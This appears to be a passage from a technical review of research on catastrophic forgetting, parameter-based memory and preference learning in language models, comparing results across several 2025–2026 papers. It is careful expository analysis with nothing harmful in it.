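A case with two correct answers shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose the original model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If it removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use B brings the probability of B close to 1. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence, taken this time from the new model to the old, is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct solution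 with the smallest divergence in this direction.

By their account, training doesn't have to be on-policy to limit forgetting. For the digit task, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. They say they don't know why a larger shift in the model's predictions on the new task harms its performance on old ones.

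### Which part of reinforcement learning protects

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on instruction following, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A much larger Llama model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, were:

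| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative drop is a small improvement. AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary chat requests, was the closest of the paper's tests to what an assistant does. The original model won 41.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4. It won 11.6% after fine-tuning on MMLU and 41.2% after reinforcement learning on MMLU.

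Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in more than the source of the answers. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in both papers, compares each answer with others to the same question and makes the worse ones less likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less than GRPO but in most cases forgot about as little. In *RL's Razor*, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers kept old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. On-policy data is therefore the most likely cause of the difference in forgetting.

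To avoid severe forgetting, the training answers have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. The model still forgot severely when its original version wrote all the answers before training began. When the current version wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model reached about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning, or better, with mild forgetting or none.

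The papers agree less about KL divergence. Chen, Razin and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, but divergence was a poor guide to which fine-tuning variants caused more forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU from its own earlier answers, it dropped 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3. When it learned from the larger model's answers, it dropped only 28.9 points, despite a higher divergence of 48.4. The team estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

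### On-policy training from example answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but operators often have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses such examples for on-policy training. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is a copy that also has the example answer in its context window. Training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's answer.

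SDFT works only if the model can make good use of an example. On the tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of requests without an example and all of them with one. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning, so the student's training target was closer to the original model. When one model learned three tasks in a row, SDFT preserved its performance on the earlier ones, while under ordinary fine-tuning it lost its ability to do each task once training on the next began. A user's rewrite of a bad answer could in principle serve as the example, though these experiments used prepared datasets.

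Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, change the replayed data instead of the training objective. After each task, the current model answers old questions again. Software scores these answers, keeps the best, and mixes a small number into the training data for the next task. They tested this on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes meeting summaries, code completion and simplifying German news. With Qwen 2.5 7B and a replay budget of 1%, the results were:

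| Method | Final average score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 | −13.9 |
| Replay of the original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| SDFT | 61.2 | −1.0 |
| On-policy replay | 65.5 | −2.3 |

The right-hand column compares each task's score just after the model learned it with its score at the end. SDFT forgot the least but also learned less. It scored 27.8 on meeting summaries, compared with 59.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. With a budget of 10%, replaying the original answers gave a slightly higher final average than on-policy replay (66.1 against 65.9), though it still caused more forgetting.

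The researchers also replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best. At the 10% budget, earlier tasks then lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 when the original answers were replayed. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that the benefit comes from on-policy data. But the worst answers were on-policy too, so the result fits better with the conclusion in the body of the paper, that selecting good answers was decisive.

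Another version kept the answers in which the model was most confident, so it didn't need an answer key. It did nearly as well overall, but on one arithmetic task it scored 59.6 instead of 67.7, because the model was confident in some wrong answers and was then trained on them.

### Ordinary fine-tuning with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting in these comparisons comes from the training settings. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each change to its weights. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, training takes more, smaller steps.

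In one test, they re-ran the tool-use experiment from the self-distillation paper on Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Average of six old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2% | 65.0% |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3% | 63.5% |

Choosing settings by the tool-use score alone would favor the more aggressive fine-tuning run, which scores one point higher on tool use but nine points lower on everything else.

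The change was larger when Joshi and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment from *Retaining by Doing* on Llama 3.1 8B. With the learning rate from that paper's released script, fine-tuning gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other abilities. With a fifth of that rate and batches of 16 instead of 128, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and about half a point on the other abilities. Reinforcement learning gained 12.0 and lost 1.2. The appendix of *Retaining by Doing* lists a learning rate one-tenth of the script's, but the script's rate reproduces the severe forgetting, so the published results probably used that rate.

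Better settings did not always bring ordinary fine-tuning level with other methods. On questions from the American bar exam, Joshi and colleagues searched 21 combinations of settings for the best sum of gain and retention. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points, fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. Reinforcement learning also did better than fine-tuning when Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU. It gained 8.7 points and lost 0.1, while fine-tuning gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

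SDFT tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but models trained with it too forgot badly at high ones. Training also took about 1.9 times as much computation, so an operator has to weigh the extra computation against a more careful search for a learning rate.

### How far the results conflict

In the re-runs, supervised fine-tuning kept old abilities about as well as the on-policy methods in several cases where it had seemed to fail. This refutes the strong claim that supervised fine-tuning has to forget because it is off-policy. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that on-policy training suffers less from badly chosen settings and sometimes reaches trade-offs that supervised fine-tuning can't.

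*RL's Razor* does not depend on the strong claim, since its best result on the digit task came from supervised fine-tuning with well-chosen labels. Small steps may be another way to stay near the original model. Joshi and colleagues looked for signs during training that would reveal forgetting without testing old abilities. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task separated the good runs from the bad. KL divergence on the new task is the obvious measure to try next.

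The disagreement over the chemistry benchmark is harder to explain. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated their chemistry experiment on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and report that fine-tuning to high accuracy substantially damaged old abilities at every size. Using the same benchmark and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Poor tuning doesn't obviously account for the difference, because the settings listed in *RL's Razor* include the learning rate, batch size and number of passes that Joshi and colleagues chose. Joshi and colleagues did not re-run the 3-billion-parameter experiments. They say they had trouble reproducing the full extent of forgetting reported in the self-distillation paper and don't know why.

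It is also unclear how well gentle settings limit forgetting over many updates. Joshi and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in sequence without severe forgetting. In the on-policy replay experiments, ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001, as low as in the gentle tool-use run, and still lost 13.9 points over eight tasks. Those runs used batches of 128 and three to seven passes through each dataset instead of two, and nobody tuned them for retention. An assistant that updated its weights weekly would reach eight updates in two months.

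### From benchmarks to one person's preferences

All these experiments teach a model well-defined tasks from large datasets. The chemistry set has 2,674 training examples and the tool-use set has 4,046, and a program can check every answer. A user who asks for short answers between meetings gives the model only one sentence to learn from, and no program can check whether an explanation was the length she wanted. Joshi and colleagues also leave low-rank fine-tuning, which produces personal adapters, to later work.

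An average over many abilities can hide the loss that would matter most to her. After the chemistry training with SDFT, the model's scores fell by 3.2 points on average, but its IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 57.7%. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as length limits, so it is the closest of these benchmarks to her request. With ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, the IFEval score fell by 9 points. After the bar exam training, it fell by about 23 points with both methods.

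Even a perfect IFEval score wouldn't show that the model had kept her preference for short answers. IFEval includes each instruction in the prompt, but a preference stored in the weights has to work when she doesn't repeat it. MMLU checks only which option the model picks. A model could keep all its benchmark scores and still send her a full page. KL divergence measures how much the model's behaviour changed overall, not which habit it lost. A more direct test would be to save a few of her work questions, ask them again after every update, and count the words in the answers.

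These experiments also count every drop as damage, although an assistant ought to lose a preference that its user has given up.

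## Experiments that store new memories in separate parameters

The two-weight model could learn task B without losing task A when B had its own weight and the software switched that weight off for task A. Several groups have tried the same idea on language models, leaving most or all of the trained weights unchanged and storing new learning in separate parameters. Each method needs a way to decide when those parameters take effect.

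### One adapter per user

When each user has a personal adapter, the software selects it by account and loads it at the start of a session. Training on a user's sessions changes only that user's adapter, so it can't alter anyone else's answers.

While it is loaded, though, the adapter affects everything the model does. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that low-rank updates act on all the text the model processes, so a change made for one subject can affect any other. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with adapters for ten simulated users. On average, the model's score fell from 72.0% to 70.1% on MMLU, from 75.2% to 73.8% on school mathematics problems, and from 81.7% to 77.9% on IFEval. These losses are modest, but the largest is on IFEval, which includes tests of length limits.

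Longer training can do far more damage. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter and by 89% when they trained all the weights.

### Writing to a few slots in a large memory

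Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted each new fact to change far fewer parameters. They replaced one layer in the middle of the model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which the model gets from it. For each piece of text, the layer runs four lookups. Each lookup picks the 32 slots whose keys best match the text, and the layer combines the values of the selected slots.

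Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused serious forgetting, since some slots do general work such as predicting grammar. The method therefore ranks slots by a score borrowed from document search:

*score = (reads of this slot / all reads in the batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))*

*B* is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of ordinary training text, and *b* is the number in which the model read the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of the reads for a new fact and was read in nine background batches scores 0.046, while a slot that accounts for 5% of the reads but was read in every background batch scores zero. Training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots.

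With this method, the Natural Questions score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. The absolute difference in scores was smaller than the percentages suggest. The ordinary model's score fell by 89%, from about 0.14 out of 1 to about 0.02, judging its starting score by runs with learning rates too low to change anything.

The training settings also differed, because Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimizer that suited it best, and sparse fine-tuning benefited from a simpler one. Sparse fine-tuning still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer, and it kept its advantage when they varied the learning rate and other settings. This partly addresses Joshi and colleagues' concern about badly tuned baselines.

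They also looked at where the model stores a fact. One fact was that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The model read the same 169 slots for the question and every training paraphrase, and training 25 slots was enough for a correct answer. Facts typically had 100 to 500 shared slots.

Lin and colleagues mention learning a user's preference from a single message as a possible use, but they tested only facts, and they grant that looking up text is the natural solution for those today. The ranking may also fail to protect preferences, because it protects slots that the background text uses, and ordinary web text would rarely use the slots that hold one user's request for short answers. A later message about answer length could therefore overwrite that request even if the user hadn't changed her mind.

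Goyal and colleagues at the University of Michigan partly checked this independently. They took an existing model with half a billion parameters, replaced three of its layers with memory layers, and trained the new layers to repair the damage caused by the replacement. Sparse updates again taught the model new facts with little forgetting, while training all the weights made it worse at mathematics. They also tried a second ranking rule, which favours slots that the new text uses unexpectedly often. This rule preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions but worse when it learned from another, so it is still unclear how best to choose slots.

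### Blocks that update at different rates

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) update different parts of a model at different rates. They describe a standard language model as having two extremes: attention layers, which respond to every new piece of text and lose it all when the context ends, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge and never change after training. Their "continuum memory system" adds intermediate rates with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which collects its errors over a fixed number of steps and then updates.

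Suppose the blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the fastest block changes ten times, the middle one twice and the slowest once. One unusual evening should mostly affect the fastest block, while weeks of long statistics explanations would reach the slower ones. If the fast block loses something, the model can recover part of it from a slower block that still holds it.

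This nearly gives each piece of knowledge its own rate of decay, but the rate applies to a whole block. Training, rather than the designer, determines which facts go in which block.

The group built a test model called Hope on this design. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) report in *Introducing Nested Learning* that it did better than several other architectures at predicting text and finding details planted in long documents. They announced the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The group is more cautious in its next paper, saying that updating blocks at different rates can postpone forgetting, but that the model still has the same capacity and forgetting can return when the blocks' updates coincide.

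### Consolidation during sleep

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds parameters for new learning. While the model is awake, it takes in text and its blocks update at different rates. Before a fast block updates, the model enters a sleep phase, in which it receives no outside data and transfers that block's contents to the next slower block.

To make the transfer, the software first computes the fast block's update without applying it. It then copies the model, applies the update to the copy, and adds a new expert to the copy's slower block. An expert is a small set of weights that a component called a router switches on for some inputs. Training changes only the new expert until the copy (the student) answers as the old model (the teacher) does. Finally, the software applies the update and clears the temporary experts in the fast block so that it can reuse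 their space.

The model generates its own training text. As in self-distillation fine-tuning, the student writes answers and learns from the teacher's word probabilities. The student also continues passages that the teacher wrote, and receives a reward when its continuation matches the teacher's in meaning and wording.

The new parameters can be present from the start and stay masked until the model needs them. In that case, the operator has to decide in advance how many to reserve, and they can run out.

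In the second part of sleep, which the paper calls dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. (OpenAI's "dreaming" is a different process that works on text memory.) The router switches on an extra expert at random to bring in unrelated knowledge. Software selects the most promising passages, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for passages that improved the copy's test score. This reward requires a test with known answers, which usually doesn't exist for a personal preference.

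To test knowledge incorporation, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn from short passages and then answer questions without seeing them. They compared sleep with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also learns to write its own training data. The scores are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
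| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the self-written practice material, and SEAL also gets most of that gain. The test with 200 passages had 974 questions, so sleep's lead over SEAL is about 29 answers. In another test, on abstract puzzles, sleep succeeded in 80% of attempts and SEAL in 72.5%. That test had eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the difference is three attempts out of 40.

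The continual-learning experiments test forgetting more directly. In one, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to sort short texts into categories that were added over time. On all three datasets, the sleep method was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods tested. In another, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages that weren't in its training data. After studying both languages, a model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained. With three consolidation stages, the model did nearly as well as when it had studied each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than relying on the context window for at least one of the languages.

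Consolidation trains the student to keep answering as the teacher did, so it would preserve an outdated preference for short answers just as it preserves Manchu grammar.

### A memory state that becomes an adapter

RPMem, which Zhao and colleagues developed at Fudan University and Alibaba, is designed for a single user's sessions. It produces a personal adapter without training one. After each session, a frozen language model reads the transcript, and a second network compresses the result into a block of numbers that has the same size however long the session was. A small network called a gate merges this block with the state left by earlier sessions:

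*new state = z × old state + (1 − z) × session memory*

The gate computes a separate *z*, between 0 and 1, for every number in the state. If *z* is 0.7, an old value of 0.2 and a session value of 1 combine to 0.44. This is the Kalman filter's update with a gain of 1 − *z*, except that the gain depends on what the session contains. When the user returns, a decoder turns the state into LoRA weights for the model that answers her.

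Training happens in two stages before deployment. In the first, the compressor and decoder learn to produce an adapter that makes the model answer as though it had the session's text in its context window. In the second, the gate learns from questions with known answers about simulated users' histories. No further training happens after that, and adding a session takes 0.043 seconds.

Storing each session in separate parameters was of little use without merging them. On PERMA, a test of preferences that form and change over many sessions, RPMem scored 85.5%, compared with 54.2% for averaging the adapters from all sessions and 13.8% for stacking them side by side. Stacking preserves every adapter, but its score was about what guessing would get with eight options.

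After five more sessions, a session on a new topic kept only about 12% of the weight the formula had given it, and one that added to a known topic kept about 6%. Accuracy still hardly changed, going from 86.7% just after the relevant session to 86.5% after others had followed. The gate also reduced the weight of earlier sessions on the same topic faster than that of sessions on other topics. This helps when a new preference replaces an old one, but it might hurt a user who wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening, since both preferences concern the same topic.

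The same base model scored 72.5% on PERMA when given the full transcript and 55.5% when given passages retrieved from it. Metis, another system that stores memory as numbers inside a model, scored 80.2%. These comparisons favour RPMem because its gate had trained on nine of PERMA's ten simulated users before the test on the tenth, while the other systems had no such training. When Zhao and colleagues trained Metis on the same users for one part of PERMA, its score there rose from 80.5% to 87.0%, compared with 96.5% for RPMem on a similar base model.

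PERMA is also an imperfect test of memory. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 77.7% without any history, higher than the 74.3% that the benchmark's makers reported for it with the full history.

On PersonaMem-v2, whose histories are longer, RPMem scored 40.2%, compared with 31.6% for a model fine-tuned on the same task. PrefEval measures whether a system still follows a preference after unrelated turns. After 10 turns, RPMem scored 69.8% and LightMem, a text-memory system, scored 81.3%. After 300 turns, RPMem was slightly ahead, at 74.8% against 73.5%.

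RPMem also weakens the objection that an operator has to remake every personal adapter when it changes the base model. Because the stored state doesn't depend on the model that answers, the operator can train one new decoder and reuse every user's state. Training the decoder took 6.7 hours on eight graphics processors for a 4-billion-parameter model and 38 hours on 32 for a 35-billion-parameter one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one halfway through users' histories, the system scored 76.0%, 10 points lower than with a gate trained for the smaller model.

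### Changing one preference and leaving another alone

Benchmark scores don't show whether the state keeps preferences separate. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two invented histories that were identical except for one preference about learning materials. In the first, the user needed materials that don't depend on clear sight. In the second, she disliked video and audio and preferred to read. In both, she drove only cars with manual transmission, and the same ten unrelated exchanges followed.

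They then asked the system which resources were best for learning Python, giving it only the question and the options. With the first history it chose audiobooks, and with the second it chose printed books. When asked about a rental car for a trip to Miami, it chose the manual Volkswagen Golf with both histories. Reversing the order of the options changed none of these answers.

This is good evidence that the stored numbers, rather than a habit of picking the second or third option, determined the answers. But it is a single case with two preferences on very different subjects. More similar preferences, such as how someone wants questions answered at work and in the evening, would be harder to keep apart.

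Zhao and colleagues processed each history from the beginning and compared the resulting states, rather than editing a stored preference. An operator with only the first state would have no way to find and change the numbers that stand for audiobooks.

### Learning from feedback while in use

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a prototype that learns from how well its answers worked, whereas RPMem learns from what a session contains. The system sits behind an ordinary chat interface and saves each exchange, with a score, in a buffer. While one processor answers requests, another draws batches from the buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on them, and loads the new version into the running model.

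A deployed assistant can answer each request only once, so it can't write a group of answers and compare them as GRPO does. Fallah and colleagues therefore used methods that learn from single answers. The most successful was a form of self-distillation in which the model learns to match a copy of itself that receives the feedback on an answer.

They tested it on 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B had to follow its operator's rules while another model, which adapted its attacks, tried to make it break them. The percentages show how often the model kept the rules, except for forgetting, which is the drop on earlier scenarios in points:

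| Method | Scenarios not yet seen | Forgetting | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback kept as text in the context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The column for unseen scenarios is the fairer measure, because by the end the model had trained on all the others. The forgetting column covers only earlier scenarios of the same kind, not the model's other abilities. The text version was also basic. It pasted in up to 20,000 tokens (word pieces) of past feedback and dropped the oldest, without summarizing the feedback or selecting what was relevant.

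With self-distillation, the final score was 45.3% when the system discarded each exchange after one training update and 75.2% when it reused exchanges for up to 50 updates. With REINFORCE++, a simpler method, training collapsed with the same 50-update limit because the stored answers came from versions of the model that were too old.

A program, not users, gave all of this feedback by checking each answer against fixed rules. The model also learned to resist users' requests, whereas a personal assistant has to learn from them.

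### Compared with text memory

The only evidence for most of these methods comes from the teams that designed them. The exception is sparse memory fine-tuning, which Goyal and colleagues repeated on an even smaller model. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though Zhao and colleagues also tested RPMem on one with 35 billion.

RPMem has the most complete cost figures. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a full transcript and with Mem0, a system that extracts short notes and searches them, after 64 sessions with one user:

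| Store | Size per user | Time to add a session | Past text read per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.14 MiB | – | 28,498 tokens |
| Mem0 notes | 20.0 MiB | 12.6 seconds | 442 tokens |
| RPMem | 36.6 MiB | 0.04 seconds | none |

RPMem's store would need about 3.8 petabytes for a hundred million users, about 265 times as much as the transcripts. But RPMem gives the model less to read. On histories of about 32,000 tokens, the model took 0.055 seconds to process a question with RPMem and 4.3 seconds with the full transcript. An operator would also need an estimated 338 GPU-hours to train the shared compressor and decoder, regardless of the number of users.

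RPMem's size stays fixed as sessions accumulate, so it has to lose detail. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about specific facts from long conversations, accuracy was 17.0% with RPMem, 22.0% with retrieved text passages, and 63.0% with the relevant sessions in the context window. Parameters may be adequate for storing general preferences, such as a liking for short answers, but specific facts, such as the date of an exam, are safer stored as text.

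The memory layer that Lin and colleagues used has far more capacity, with about a billion numbers in its values. But one update can change 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or about half a million numbers, to store what a note records in a single line. Sharing the layer among all users would also mix their memories together. The sleep method gains capacity with each new expert, but every consolidation requires training, so running it separately for each user takes a lot of compute.

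People can't read any of these stores, and it is hard to delete selectively from them. An operator could undo a sparse update by restoring the old values, if it had saved them and no later update had changed the same slots. Removing a sleep expert would discard everything the model consolidated at that time, and the fast block would still have its own update. With RPMem, deleting the whole state is easy, but each session's contribution is blended into all the later ones. To remove one session, the operator would have to rebuild the state from the others. At 0.043 seconds each, rebuilding from 63 sessions would take under three seconds, but the operator would need to have kept their transcripts, or at least the compressed version of each session.

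## Tests with simulated users: learning preferences and noticing changes

Checking whether a stored preference is right requires knowing what the user actually wants. Real users rarely have a written list of their preferences, and they may be unsure of them. Researchers therefore have a second language model play the user. They give it a personality and a list of preferences, hide the list from the assistant, and run a series of sessions. They then compare the list with what the assistant stored or how it behaved.

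Tests with simulated users can be live or use fixed histories. In a live test, the simulated user reacts to what the assistant does, so each assistant builds up its own history, including its mistakes. In a test with fixed histories, researchers write the conversations beforehand, and every system reads the same ones before answering questions. Fixed histories take fewer resources and make systems easier to compare. But a mistaken note can't affect later conversations in these tests, so only a live test could show whether the note leads to conversations that seem to confirm it.

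### Learning from a user who objects

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) ran live tests with 100 simulated users. Each user has three preferences, such as replies of at most three sentences, or one small step at a time with a pause for confirmation. In each of 20 sessions, the user needs help with a new problem that the assistant can't see. The team repeated the 20 sessions with five sets of questions covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine.

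The simulated user keeps a draft answer and may update it only when a reply is helpful and respects all three preferences. Otherwise it must object and leave the draft unchanged. For example, if the user wants explanations in three sentences, it must object to a correct explanation in four. Task success is the share of final drafts that are correct, and user effort is the number of objections per session.

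After each session, the assistant rereads the conversation and its current notes, then rewrites the notes, a step the team calls reflection. The notes record the preferences, when they apply, and what satisfied them. At the start of the next session, the software puts all the notes into the context window. Before each reply, another model call picks out the relevant ones. After 20 sessions, the notes average 216 tokens, compared with 21,748 for the transcripts, so all the notes fit in the context window.

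The quality of the notes depends on the reflections, so the team also used reinforcement learning to train two small models to write better reflections. Each model writes eight reflections on the same conversation. Another language model, the judge, scores each reflection from 0 to 3, mainly by whether it covers every preference the user enforced and invents none. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the higher-scoring reflections more likely. This scoring is possible because the simulated user has to flag each message in which it objects, and the judge uses those flags to determine what the reflection should contain.

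| Assistant | Success: no memory | Memory | Trained reflections | Objections: no memory | Memory | Trained reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | – | 3.00 | 2.65 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | – | 2.98 | 1.96 | – |

Qwen performed slightly worse with memory than without it until it was trained to write useful notes. The training also caused some catastrophic forgetting. Models that practised writing reflections became worse at ordinary replies, so the team had to choose the training settings carefully.

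For Llama 3.3 70B, the reductions in objections and conversation length grew fastest in the first five sessions and then levelled off. With Mem0's searchable notes instead, the same model reached 43.3% success with 2.19 objections. Mehri and colleagues found that Mem0 tended to save facts from the answers, while their reflections saved how the user wanted to be helped. Putting past conversations into the context window led to less success than using no memory, although on the logic questions, including the last three conversations led to fewer objections than the notes did (1.68 against 1.89).

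In another run, the researchers gave the 70B model the true preferences at the start of every session. It averaged 46.3% success and 1.61 objections across the five sets. Success with the notes matched this, and Mehri and colleagues conclude that notes learned from interaction hold useful details that a bare list lacks. But when the simulated users had no preferences at all, success was 62.3%. Having three preferences therefore lowered success by about 20 points, and telling the model what they were recovered fewer than five of those points. Better memory would not recover the rest, which comes from difficulty in satisfying the preferences or from the rule that throws away helpful replies.

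The team repeated the comparison with 19 people from a university, who worked through three problems in a row with each version of the assistant. When all three were coding problems, the median conversation about the third took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. When the three were a writing task, a mathematics task and a coding task, it took 4 turns with memory and 8 without. Participants said that restating a preference still worked better than relying on the assistant's memory. Memory therefore helped real users as well as simulated ones, but the researchers had assigned most of the preferences. The study also took each person only about an hour and a half, so it didn't test how the assistant handles preferences that change from one week to the next.

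### A long-term and a short-term vector

In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) gave 60 simulated users an average of 43 preferences each. Three preferences fit easily into a context window, but with this many the assistant had to choose which ones to load. Each user completed 60 sessions of mathematics and coding problems in the MultiSessionCollab environment.

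Their system, VARS, uses a small model to turn conversations into cards, each with a condition ("solving algebra") and an action ("show each step"). Preferences that always apply go straight into the context window, up to a limit of ten. For the rest, a frozen model scores how relevant each card is to the request, and VARS adds a bonus for the user:

*score = relevance + (β_L·z_L + β_S·z_S)·v*

Here *v* is a list of 256 numbers that describes the card, *z_L* is the user's long-term vector, *z_S* is the short-term vector, and the two β values set how much each vector counts. Both vectors start at zero. The long-term vector carries over from session to session, while the short-term vector fades from turn to turn and resets to zero at the start of each session.

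VARS takes its feedback from the user's next message. Words such as "thanks" or "continue" count as approval, and "redo" or "incorrect" as disapproval. Approval moves both vectors towards the cards just used, and disapproval moves them away. VARS also uses a rough rule to decide which part of an answer the feedback was about. If the user disapproves even though the assistant had a clearly relevant card, VARS attributes the disapproval to the model's failure to follow the card and changes the vectors very little.

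The results cover 3,600 sessions per method:

| Method | Success | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Reflection | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| VARS without the vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| Every card in the context | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

The difference in success between VARS and reflection could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). The evidence is stronger that VARS reduced timeouts (*p* = 0.046) and how much the user had to write (*p* = 0.021), but these results come from one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would put the *p*-value for timeouts above the usual threshold of 0.05. An assistant with no memory solved as many problems as one with reflection. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that success depends largely on how well the model solves problems, and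 that memory mainly saves the user effort.

The vectors' effect is less clear. After 60 sessions, the long-term vectors had an average length of 0.0033. If the card vectors have a length of about one, as embeddings often do, the resulting bonus is so small that it can only reorder cards that were nearly tied, unless the β values are very large. This alone seems unlikely to have cut timeouts from 44.3% to 26.4%, so the short-term vectors or some other difference between the runs may account for much of the drop. Users with similar preferences had slightly more similar long-term vectors, but the correlation was only 0.04.

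In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, success was 74.0% with both vectors, 72.7% with only the short-term vector, 71.3% with only the long-term one, and 70.0% with neither. Each condition had 150 sessions, so the best and worst differed by only six successes. These results are only weak support for keeping separate records of passing moods and lasting habits, though the idea is sensible.

### Four simulated months

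In both of these tests, the users' preferences stayed the same from the first session to the last. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a live test in which preferences also change. It follows four simulated users through 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users are based on characters from two television comedies, with names and workplaces altered so that a model can't guess their preferences from prior knowledge of the shows.

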